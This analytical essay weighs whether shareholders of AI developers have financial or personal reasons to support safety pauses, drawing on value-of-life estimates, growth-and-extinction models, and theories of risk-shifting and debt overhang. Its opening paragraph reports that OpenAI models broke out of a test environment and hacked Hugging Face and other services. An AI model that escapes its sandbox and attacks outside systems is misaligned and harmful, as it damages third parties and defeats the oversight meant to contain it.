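The pauses that developers have carried out are at the short end of the table. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement on August 18.

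OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It did say that monitoring takes extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The monitoring covers training, testing and some internal use, and it continues after a pause ends. Over a few years it could easily cost shareholders more than the two weeks did.

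Anthropic's delay was longer. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers can still use all of its current models.

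Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but he gave no cost either. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks, it would cost about 1.1% of the company's value, or $14 billion to $19 billion. The true cost is probably lower, since sales of current models continue. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. RogerDearnaley said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival. But if each model speeds up work on the next, six weeks now could become a longer delay later.

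Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise makes it unlikely that investors expected a very large loss from the delay, but they may have expected a small one. The shares had been below $83 the week before, and a 1% loss would be impossible to see among swings of that size. In the same essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which investors may have welcomed. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

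None of this shows how much the delays reduced the risk of extinction, and neither company has offered an estimate. The reduction depends on what the companies did with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the first slowdowns were a good step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". Adler wanted predictable pacing, verifiable by outsiders, across all the leading developers.

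### One voice among thousands, and the date of sale

An ordinary shareholder has almost no say in whether a pause happens. Employees other than the cofounders get an extra class of voting stock, Class E, but Anthropic's prospectus limits its votes to a few matters. Having little influence doesn't change whether the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, but it can make both too small to care about.

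Suppose the open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI developers had backed raised the chance of a joint pause by one percentage point, and that each signer contributed equally. If the pause would be worth $1.4 million to an employee with $44 million in shares, as in the earlier example, signing was worth about $10 to that employee. If the pause would instead reduce the value of the shares by 30%, signing cost the employee about $80. Either amount matters less than whether the employee's manager approves of signing.

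If Amodei's stake is worth $20 billion, the same favorable pause would be worth about $620 million to him. If his decision raised the chance of the pause by ten percentage points, his expected gain would be $62 million, while a pause that cost 30% would give him an expected loss of about $470 million. Any effect equity has on decisions about a pause therefore comes mostly through a handful of people.

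The date of sale matters too. Someone who sells before the danger arrives gains nothing financially from a lower risk, but avoids the cost of a pause if they sell before news of it affects the share price. An employee who plans to sell everything in 2027 and thinks the danger is five years away has a financial reason to hope that any costly pause starts in 2028. Whoever buys the shares then faces the same trade-off between the cost of a pause and a lower risk, usually with less influence over the company and less knowledge of the danger.

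## Add the holder's own life and other concerns

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that shareholders would die too. Nobody would knowingly help to kill themselves for money they couldn't spend, so how a pause affects their shares seems irrelevant.

People accept some risk of death for money, though. Loggers and roofers want to live as much as anyone, but higher pay draws some of them into dangerous work. Economists use such wages to estimate how people trade money against risk. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that 21 of the 26 studies behind its standard figure for valuing mortality risk compared pay with danger on the job. Higher pay is an incentive to take the risk even for a worker who turns the job down because their fear of dying is stronger.

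The incentive that a stake adds is the difference between the holder's incentives and those of an otherwise identical person who has no shares. That person has the same reasons to stay alive. In the earlier example, a pause cuts a $10 million stake to $7 million and raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, so the stake's expected value falls by $2.35 million. The stake therefore adds a reason to oppose the pause, and a holder who supports it does so despite the shares. Much of the appeal of the "worthless shares" argument probably comes from mistaking the wish to live for an incentive created by the shares.

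If a pause costs little enough to pass the break-even test, the holder's financial interest and wish to live both favor it. Otherwise the two conflict, and the holder's choice depends on which is stronger.

### The price of the holder's life

Let L be the amount of money that the holder considers as good as staying alive, not counting the shares. Survival is then worth V + L without the pause and V′ + L with it, so the holder should support the pause if

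s′(V′ + L) > s(V + L),

or equivalently if

L > (sV − s′V′)/(s′ − s).

The right side is the expected financial loss divided by the reduction in the risk of death. In the example, it is $2.35 million divided by 0.05, or $47 million. A holder who refuses the pause on these terms values their own life at less than $47 million.

If the pause raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 91%, the guess for one company pausing alone, the holder's expected loss is $2.63 million, and they would have to value their own life at more than $263 million to favor the pause. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold would be about $2.7 billion. So someone can value staying alive very highly and still refuse a costly and ineffective pause.

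US agencies put a dollar value on this trade when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. In EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die.

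The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates regularly, gives a current figure of $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's figure as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Both central figures are far below $47 million. At $14.2 million, five percentage points of survival are worth $710,000 to the holder, who would still be $1.64 million worse off with the pause.

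Including L multiplies the break-even loss by 1 + L/V, where V is the value of the stake. If L is $14.2 million, the break-even loss rises from 5.3% to 12.7% for the $10 million stake, but only to 7.0% for a $44 million stake. The 30% pause is worthwhile for the holder only if the stake is below about $3 million, and the typical Anthropic employee probably has a larger stake.

However, this comparison applies the official value to a much larger risk than it is meant for. EPA uses it for reductions in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, while five percentage points spread over a decade would be 5 in 1,000 a year. EPA also warns that the measure is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. No single price works for both small and large risks. At $14.2 million, a person would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, which most people can afford. To avoid certain death, most people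 would give up everything they own, which would still fall far short of $14.2 million, yet hardly anyone would accept certain death in return for that sum.

The official value is also an average, and someone with $10 million in shares is richer than most Americans. Kearsley assumes that the value rises in proportion to income as the country grows richer. If the same were true across individuals, someone with ten times the average income would value their life at about $141 million. That is enough to justify the pause that cuts the risk by five points, but not the pause that cuts it by one point.

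### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Whether a rich holder should give up money for safety depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this for society as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simpler of its two models, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration.

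The right time to stop depends on how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for the average American today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. Another year of AI brings a 10% gain in consumption and a 1% risk to life, so continuing makes sense until the ratio reaches 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives are better and an extra dollar adds less to them.

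A number called γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable if γ is 1, a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3. With γ at 1, Jones finds that people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, they should accept a total risk of about 2%. But if the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't run the AI at all at any of these values of γ.

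In Jones's second model, people take a single risk of extinction when they adopt the technology, and growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year. Jones also tries a version in which AI halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and one in which consumption becomes infinite. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
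|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the bottom two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can do only a limited amount of good for a person. Longer life has a much larger effect, since it is what extinction would take away.

Jones writes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to take such gambles. The same curves can be applied to a shareholder. Suppose a shareholder would consume $40,000 a year without their shares and can spend another 4% of the shares' value each year. With $10 million in shares they consume $440,000 a year, and with $7 million, $320,000.

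| Chance of survival | Break-even loss, shares only | With own life, γ = 1 | With own life, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 5.3% | 39% | 88% |
| 90% to 91% | 1.1% | 10% | 50% |

The 30% pause fails both tests when only the shares count, but it passes three of the other four. The self-preservation objection is therefore strong against the assumption that a rich shareholder will oppose every costly pause. A person who wants money only for their own comfort, and who believes the pause would make them five percentage points more likely to live, should usually accept it. The pause still fails when it reduces risk only slightly and money keeps much of its value for the holder.

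### Why people who dislike extinction may still risk it

Grace, on the AI Impacts page, argues that people with ordinary values might still help to bring about extinction, partly because most of the harm falls on others, which economists call an externality. Grace imagines someone choosing between a human lawyer for $10,000 and an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes that relying on AI systems gradually takes power away from humanity, and cares about that, but their own contribution is tiny and they'd rather keep the $9,900.

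An engineer at an AI company may contribute far more than one customer does, but other people still bear nearly all of the harm. At 83 million expected deaths per percentage point, a pause that raises survival by five points prevents 415 million expected deaths, of which the holder's own accounts for 0.05. If the pause takes 30% off Anthropic's value, its shareholders together lose an expected $306 billion to $411 billion, depending on which report of the company's value is right. That is roughly $740 to $990 for each expected death prevented. A shareholder might reasonably refuse to pay $47 million to save their own life, but would find it hard to defend refusing to pay $1,000 per life when everyone's lives are counted.

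Grace's other reason is the coordination problem mentioned earlier, that holding back achieves less if others will take the risk anyway. Many people might use a dangerous system that none of them would have chosen to use alone. For a shareholder, this problem explains the difference between the $47 million pause and the $263 million pause. A holder who values their life at $100 million should support the first and refuse the second, even though both cost 30% and the danger without a pause is 10% in each case.

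Delay makes both problems worse. Grace points out that AI might not cause a catastrophe until decades after the decisions that led to it, and that people care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. Some people also say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake.

To estimate how much everyone together would pay to avoid the danger, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

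The benefit of spending also depends on how well it works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. People who care only about themselves should then spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. For the US, that is about $4.7 trillion a year, more than twice the highest reported value of Anthropic.

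Jones's inputs are mostly guesses, so he also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. Otherwise, the case for some spending is strong. Jones doesn't try to settle whether a pause is the best thing to spend on. But his estimate illustrates the externality, since people would pay for safety that no shareholder has a financial reason to provide.

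### Family and future people

Most holders care about more than their own lives. Suppose a parent values their own life at the official $14.2 million and each child's at twice that. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance doubled the value for children in this way until the commission withdrew it in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). With one child, the total is $42.6 million, just short of the $47 million needed to justify the pause. With two children, it is $71 million, and the parent should support the pause even if they count nobody else.

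Having children can also make the shares more attractive. A parent who already has enough to live on may want another million dollars to leave each child a house or an income for life. But the inheritance is worthless if the children die, so this motive can't justify ignoring the risk of extinction.

People who don't yet exist have the most to lose from extinction but no influence over it. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh notes that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone today to protect them. Whether they count is an ethical question. On a person-affecting view, failing to bring someone into existence doesn't harm them, so extinction is terrible only because of the people it kills. On the total view, the loss also includes all the good lives that would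 have followed.

In Jones's simulations, even a modest concern for future people, counting as many of them as are alive today, raises average spending from 8.1% of output to 18.4%. A shareholder who cared that much about them would have a stronger reason to support a pause, but this concern would not change what the shares pay.

### Plans to give the shares away

Anthropic's cofounders plan to give shares to charity, and Fortune (2026) reported that other employees have also committed shares that could be worth billions, and that the company says it will match their contributions. Planning to give shares away can give holders more reason to worry about the share price, even though it seems to give them less.

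A holder who gives money away can keep helping people long after they would have run out of useful things to buy for themselves. If a donor can save a life for $5,000, for example, the ten-millionth dollar does about as much good as the first. The diminishing value of money, which made the rich holder in Jones's framework cautious, then almost disappears. Influence and status may have a similar effect. In an August 2025 presentation, Jones raised the possibility that entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

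But the pause is the better choice for a donor who wants to save lives. At $5,000 per life, a $10 million donation without the pause saves 2,000 people, and a $7 million donation with it saves 1,400. After allowing for the chance of extinction, the pause lowers the expected number saved from 1,800 to 1,330, a loss of 470 lives, but it also prevents 415 million expected deaths. Someone who would oppose the pause for the sake of the 470 is either overlooking those deaths or doesn't believe the pause would work.

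A donor could also argue that the money will reduce the danger by paying for research or independent testing of AI models. The cofounders' pledges are worth about $110 billion at the offer price, so a 30% fall would cost their causes about $33 billion, or about 0.1% of a year's US output. If Jones's guess about the effectiveness of spending is roughly right, that money would remove well under 0.1% of the risk, while the pause in the example removes half. Early money in a small field could be far more effective than Jones assumes, but it would have to be more than a thousand times as effective to match the pause.

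Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a prediction that donors from the AI industry will favor charities that suit their interests and "be hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The article also describes groups that campaign for a pause, such as PauseAI, as unlikely to receive much of the money. A donor who believes a high share price is good for the world has both a moral and a financial reason to protect it, and may find the two hard to tell apart.

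### The hope of a much longer life

Advanced AI might also save the holder's life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it cured aging and other diseases, they might have 1,400. Someone who wanted only to maximize their expected years of life should then launch it, instead of never having it, as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below

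1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom treats these answers as incomplete. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and the calculation ignores future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A pause usually delays the technology rather than preventing it. For someone who mainly wants a very long life, the drawback of waiting is the chance of dying before it arrives, and the break-even formula applies again. If a pause raises the chance of surviving AI from 90% to 95%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of dying in the meantime is below 5.3%. Bostrom's 40-year average implies a death rate of about 2.5% a year, so this person could accept a delay of about two years. If the pause raises the chance of surviving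 AI only to 91%, the longest acceptable delay is about five months.

The limits are much longer for young people. Bostrom puts the annual death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%, so an engineer of that age would gain from waiting a year even for a one-point improvement. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often a few months or a few years, preferably once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. Old and seriously ill people have more reason to hurry, but many of them have grandchildren, and many young people have parents they don't want to lose. Bostrom guesses that these concerns are "roughly a wash".

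## Compare with the shareholders of an indebted company

Most of what a pause might save belongs to people who own no shares in the company. Shareholders of a heavily indebted company are in a similar position on a much smaller scale, because their lenders bear most of the loss if the business fails. Economists have studied this conflict between shareholders and lenders since the 1970s, and they predict that such shareholders will sometimes choose a bad gamble over a good safe project. They also predict that shareholders will sometimes refuse to pay for a precaution that is well worth its cost, which is a better model for a pause than the gamble is.

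### A share as an option on the company

*The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) is famous for a formula that gives the price of a stock option. It also points out that ordinary shares in a company with debts are a kind of option. Its example is a company that owns only shares in another company and has sold bonds due in ten years. The company can't pay dividends before then. After ten years it sells everything, pays the bondholders if it can, and gives whatever remains to the stockholders.

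If the assets are worth A at that point and the company owes D, the stockholders receive

max(A − D, 0).

A stock option has the same payoff, with the share price in place of A and the exercise price in place of D. In effect, the bondholders own the assets and have given the stockholders the right to buy them back for D. If the assets are worth 100 and the debt is 80, the stockholders keep 20. If the assets are worth 50, the stockholders get nothing, but limited liability means they don't owe the missing 30.

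The bondholders get the smaller of A, the value of the company's assets, and D, the debt it owes. *On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton 1973, published 1974) used this idea to work out what corporate debt should cost. In Merton's model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than the debt on the day it has to repay.

An option becomes more valuable when the price of the underlying asset is less predictable, because the holder collects the larger gains and doesn't bear the larger losses. The Black-Scholes formula shows by how much. If the interest rate is zero, the shares are worth

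A·N(d₁) − D·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Here A is the value of the assets today, T is the number of years until the debt is due, and σ is the volatility, a measure of how widely the value of the assets swings in a year. N(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution comes out below x.

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and a debt of 80 due in a year. Under the formula, the shares are worth 21.2 and the debt 78.8 if volatility is 20%, and 32.6 and 67.4 if it is 60%. The company as a whole is worth 100 in both cases, so the shareholders' gain of 11.4 from the higher volatility comes entirely from the lenders.

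### Risk-shifting

Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed that shareholders of an indebted company can gain even from a gamble that makes the company less valuable. Economists use the terms "risk-shifting" and "asset substitution" for this preference for riskier projects when others bear the losses.

Suppose a company owes 80 and has to choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project pays 100. The gamble pays 140 or 20, with equal chances.

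| | Safe project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 140 | 20 | 80 |
| Lenders | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The gamble is worth 20 less than the safe project, but it raises the shareholders' expected payoff from 20 to 30. The lenders lose 30 on average, of which 10 goes to the shareholders and 20 goes to no one. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

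Lenders can anticipate the gamble, and if they do, they will pay only 50 for the company's promise to repay 80. An owner who borrows on those terms ends up with 50 in cash and shares worth 30, for a total of 80. If the owner could make a believable promise to choose the safe project, the lenders would pay 80 and the shares would be worth 20, for a total of 100. The owner therefore bears the whole loss of 20 and would be better off giving up the freedom to gamble.

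The lenders could instead try to charge more. They would need a promise of 140 to lend 80 against the gamble without expecting a loss, since they would receive either 140 or 20. That would leave nothing for the shareholders in either case, so the loan would probably never happen. In Jensen and Meckling's extreme example, nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the owner has invested $10,000.

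### Debt overhang

A different problem is that shareholders may refuse to put money into something worthwhile because most of the benefit would go to the creditors. Myers (1976) described this problem, which economists now call debt overhang, in *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, published in 1977.

Suppose the company above has already committed itself to the gamble. A safety measure would raise the bad result from 20 to 70, but the shareholders would have to pay 10 for it. The company's average payoff would rise from 80 to 105, a gain of 25, which is more than the measure costs. The whole gain would go to the lenders, who would get 80 or 70, an average of 75 instead of 50. The shareholders would still get 60 or nothing, so they would refuse to pay.

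A stronger measure at the same price would give them something.

| Bad result with the measure | Value created | Lenders' gain | Shareholders' gain before paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The shareholders don't break even until the measure raises the bad result to 100, when it creates four times its cost in value. A sole owner with no debts would pay for the measure even if it raised the bad result by much less.

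Myers's argument about new investments also applies to maintaining a factory, training staff and improving efficiency, which all cost money now and make the company more valuable later. A company in trouble may need someone to "spend money to save the firm", as Myers puts it, just when its shareholders have least reason to do so, because the riskier the debt has become, the more of any improvement goes to the creditors.

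The lenders can't easily solve this with a contract. Limited liability protects shareholders from demands for more money, and a court would struggle to tell whether the company had turned down a worthwhile measure. The managers usually know best what a measure is worth, and if they act for the shareholders, they will understate its value.

But both sides can gain by renegotiating the debt. If the creditors in the example cut what they are owed from 80 to 60 in exchange for the safety measure, they receive 60 for certain instead of 50 on average. The shareholders get 80 or 10, an average of 45. Paying for the measure leaves them with 35, which is 5 more than before. Myers thinks such deals are possible but expensive, since the creditors first have to find out what the measure is worth.

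### Why a pause is closer to debt overhang

The shareholders in the risk-shifting example would turn down safety even if it cost nothing, because switching from the gamble to the safe project lowers their expected payoff by 10. They want the risk because it makes their shares valuable. The shareholders in the overhang example would not object to a free safety measure. An AI company's shareholders would object to a pause only because of its cost, and would welcome a free one because it would make them more likely to be alive and holding valuable shares.

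In the earlier example of a $10 million stake, the pause lowers the stake's value by $3 million in the 95% of futures in which people survive with a pause, for an expected cost of $2.85 million. It also raises the chance of collecting the original $10 million by five percentage points, which is worth $0.5 million. The holder therefore recovers about 18% of the cost, and nearly all of the remaining benefit goes to people who own no shares. This is like the middle row of the table above, where the shareholders pay 10 and get 5 back.

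Risk-shifting describes some other decisions better. A developer might choose between two ways of building its next model, one safer and the other faster and more profitable if nothing goes wrong. Choosing the faster one moves risk onto everyone else for a larger payoff, much as the gamble does. One could even describe ending a pause this way, because most of a pause's cost is the profit the company would have made by going faster. The difference affects what could change a shareholder's mind. If someone else paid for the pause, shareholders would have no financial reason to oppose it, whereas a shareholder who profits from a gamble has to be paid to give it up or stopped from taking it.

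### Where the comparison fails

Limited liability causes both problems in an indebted company, but it doesn't cause the problem with extinction. With unlimited liability, the shareholders would owe the missing 60 whenever the gamble failed. They would then gain or lose 60 on the gamble, for an average of zero, so they would choose the safe project and its certain 20. They would also pay 10 for the safety measure, because it would cut their expected liability by 25. Extinction, however, would leave nobody to claim damages or pay them. Unlimited liability would therefore not change the shareholders' payoff from extinction, although it would matter in a disaster that left survivors to claim damages.

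Lenders also agree to the risk in advance. They can refuse to lend, charge more interest, lend for shorter periods or write covenants, which are terms that restrict what a borrower may do. Many covenants limit dividends because, as Black and Scholes explain, a company could otherwise sell everything it owned and pay the proceeds to its stockholders, who would then have "stolen" the company from its bondholders. Other covenants limit new borrowing or require the company to keep enough cash for its daily business.

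Covenants can't prevent all risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling note that a contract that did would have to regulate almost every decision, and that the lenders would practically be running the company. But shareholders often accept fairly strict terms in return for cheaper loans. Myers compares them to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

The public has no such bargain with an AI developer. People who might die never agreed to take the risk, receive no interest for it, and can't call in a loan when the developer becomes more reckless. The eight billion people who would benefit from a pause can't meet to offer the shareholders a deal, even if they would gain far more than the shareholders would lose. Governments can impose conditions on their behalf, but only through politics, because shareholders wouldn't get a cheaper loan by accepting them.

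Shareholders survive a bankruptcy but would not survive human extinction, so shareholders in an AI company have personal reasons for caution that those of a failing steelmaker lack. Evidence about the steelmaker could therefore make AI shareholders look more reckless than they are.

Finally, an AI developer may have little debt for its value. Owning shares differs much from owning the company outright only when the company might fail to pay its debts. Suppose the company in the example had another 900 in assets. The safe project would leave it with 1,000, and the gamble with 1,040 or 920. The lenders would get their 80 in every case, so the shareholders would bear the gamble's whole expected loss of 20 and would turn it down.

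With shares worth more than a trillion dollars, Anthropic is closer to this second company than to the first. Its long-term computing commitments complicate the comparison, although buyers of the shares have presumably allowed for them. If demand for AI collapsed, the commitments would act much like debt, because suppliers would have fixed claims on a far less valuable company. Its shareholders might then start to find long shots attractive. Neither the commitments nor a collapse in demand would change what the shares pay after extinction.

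### Investors who want risk without debt

Venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in young companies, are often said to like risk, and the companies they invest in seldom have much debt. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) attributes this liking for risk to the way venture funds make most of their profit, which is from one or two companies that grow at least tenfold. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and one grows thirtyfold, that company returns $300 million, which is more than the $200 million the fund invested, even if the other 19 fail. A company that aims for steady, moderate growth is not much use to such a fund.

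An investor with many holdings can look only at the average payoff, because losses on some companies tend to offset gains on others. This isn't quite the same as a taste for risk. Founders have more reason to play safe. As the venture capitalist Josh Kopelman said, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." Founders have most of their wealth and years of work in one company.

The people who manage a venture fund have a reason to prefer risk even when it doesn't raise the fund's expected return. Their share of the profits, known as carried interest, pays out only if the fund returns more than its investors committed to it, which makes it an option on the whole fund.

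Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists persuade founders to take more risk by offering to let them sell some of their shares early if the company grows, keep them in their jobs if it struggles, and help them to a soft landing if it fails. The type of shares investors buy also matters. They usually take preferred stock, which entitles them to a fixed amount from a sale of the company before the founders receive anything.

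Suppose investors pay $40 million for 40% of a company. When it is sold, they get their money back or 40% of the sale price, whichever is larger. The founders own the rest. They could sell the company now for $50 million, or carry on with a one-in-four chance of selling it for $500 million and a three-in-four chance of ending up with nothing.

| | Founders if they sell now | Founders if they carry on and succeed |
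|---|---|---|
| Everyone has ordinary shares | $30m | $300m |
| Investors have preferred stock | $10m | $300m |

Carrying on is worth $75 million to the founders on average in both rows. With ordinary shares, many people would take the certain $30 million instead. With preferred stock, the founders give up only $10 million by carrying on, so it looks much more attractive. The investors also gain, since a quarter of their $200 million share (40% of $500 million) is $50 million, more than the $40 million they would otherwise get. The preferred stock makes the founders' shares much like an option, even though the company has borrowed nothing.

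In this example the gamble is also good for the company, whose expected value rises from $50 million to $125 million. Broughman and Wansley are more worried about customers, workers and the rest of society, who may bear some of the risk without being paid for it. They point to Uber, WeWork and FTX as companies whose investors couldn't or wouldn't prevent the founders' misbehavior. They support their theory with cases but don't measure how much extra risk companies take, and they accept that growing competition between venture capitalists could explain part of the pattern.

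The theory may describe how AI developers became so ambitious better than it describes their shareholders' current incentives. Preferred stock normally turns into ordinary shares when a company goes public, and founders with billions of dollars don't need financial protection if the company fails. The part about diversification still applies. An investor who owns shares in every leading developer loses less when one of them pauses alone, because its customers probably move to another company in the portfolio. But diversification doesn't protect an investor against extinction if it would make the whole portfolio worthless.

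### Evidence from companies in trouble

Evidence is mixed on whether failing companies gamble as often as the theory of risk-shifting suggests. Jensen and Meckling quote an earlier textbook by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, who thought conflicts between shareholders and lenders were "probably unimportant" in practice because most good investments help both. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle the matter.

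American savings and loan associations are the best-known case of gambling with other people's money. These were local lenders that took deposits and made long-term mortgage loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many of them owed their depositors more than their old mortgages were worth. The government insured the deposits, so depositors had no reason to care what the associations did with the money. It also allowed many insolvent associations to stay open, though their owners had little left to lose. Many associations moved into riskier lending, and taxpayers covered a large part of the eventual losses.

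Esty (1997), in *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, compared stockholder-owned associations with mutuals, which belong to their depositors. Stockholders gain from risk-shifting, but a mutual has no separate group of owners to benefit at the depositors' or the insurer's expense. Profits varied more at the stockholder-owned associations, and associations that converted from mutual to stock ownership put more money into risky assets. Some may have converted because they already wanted to take more risk, so ownership might not explain the whole difference.

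Gilje (2015), in an early draft of *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, warns that the government's large role in banking makes findings about banks hard to apply to industrial companies. That role makes the banking case more relevant to AI. Because of deposit insurance, depositors had no reason to charge banks for risk or to restrain them, and the cost of failure fell on a public that had agreed to nothing with the banks' owners. An AI developer's shareholders are in much the same position as those owners with respect to extinction.

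Industrial companies have usually behaved better. *How Costly is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* (Andrade and Kaplan, 1998) followed 31 companies that took on very large debts in the late 1980s and then had trouble paying them. According to Gilje, it found no sign that these companies made large or unusually risky investments. Financial trouble cost them an estimated 10% to 20% of their value, but almost nothing if they hadn't also suffered a shock to their business. The sample is small, and because the companies were mostly sound businesses with too much debt, their managers may have had more to protect than those of a company with nothing left.

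Eisdorfer (2008) reached the opposite conclusion by looking at how companies respond to uncertainty. A healthy company often puts off investing when the future becomes harder to predict, because it can learn more by waiting. A company whose shareholders want to gamble should invest more instead. Gilje reports that Eisdorfer found distressed companies did invest more when volatility was higher. The test is indirect, because Eisdorfer inferred the motive from when companies invested, which doesn't show how risky each project was.

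Gilje got around this by studying oil and gas companies, which have to report how much they spend on two kinds of drilling. They drill exploratory wells to look for new oil or gas, and development wells to tap reserves they have already proved. In the sample, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. In 13% of the annual results, a company found reserves worth at least ten times what it had spent on exploring, and in 27% it didn't recover its costs. A well takes only a month or a few months to drill, so a company close to failure could hope that a lucky one would save it. Among industrial companies, these are therefore the ones whose shareholders should be most likely to gamble.

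*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) found the opposite in 184 companies, which put a smaller share of their investment into exploration when they had more debt. The average share was 32% between 1997 and 2010. When a company's debt relative to its value was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation in the sample), the share was lower by 8.5% of that average, or nearly three percentage points. In the quarter of cases with the heaviest debts, it was 21.6% lower. The share also fell in the years before a bankruptcy.

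A company might borrow more because it already plans to drill safer wells, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Gilje used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which affected companies with similar initial debts very differently depending on their mix of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% among the companies hit hardest, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The companies hit hardest cut risky drilling relative to the others.

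This is strong evidence against the simple theory, at least for one industry. Gilje also lists several studies that agree. For example, Rauh (2009) found that companies took less risk with their pension funds as their finances got worse. In a survey of chief financial officers, Graham and Harvey (2001) found that worries about risk-shifting were the least important factor in choosing how long to borrow for. The survey result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company whose lenders already prevent risk-shifting has little reason to worry about it.

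Later work suggests that companies are most likely to gamble when their lenders haven't yet stepped in. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied US companies that operated in several industries, using hurricanes as a source of sudden financial trouble. It compared companies that a storm had hit with companies it had missed, and financially weak companies with healthy ones. The second comparison matters because a hurricane can change a healthy company's plans too, for instance by destroying a factory.

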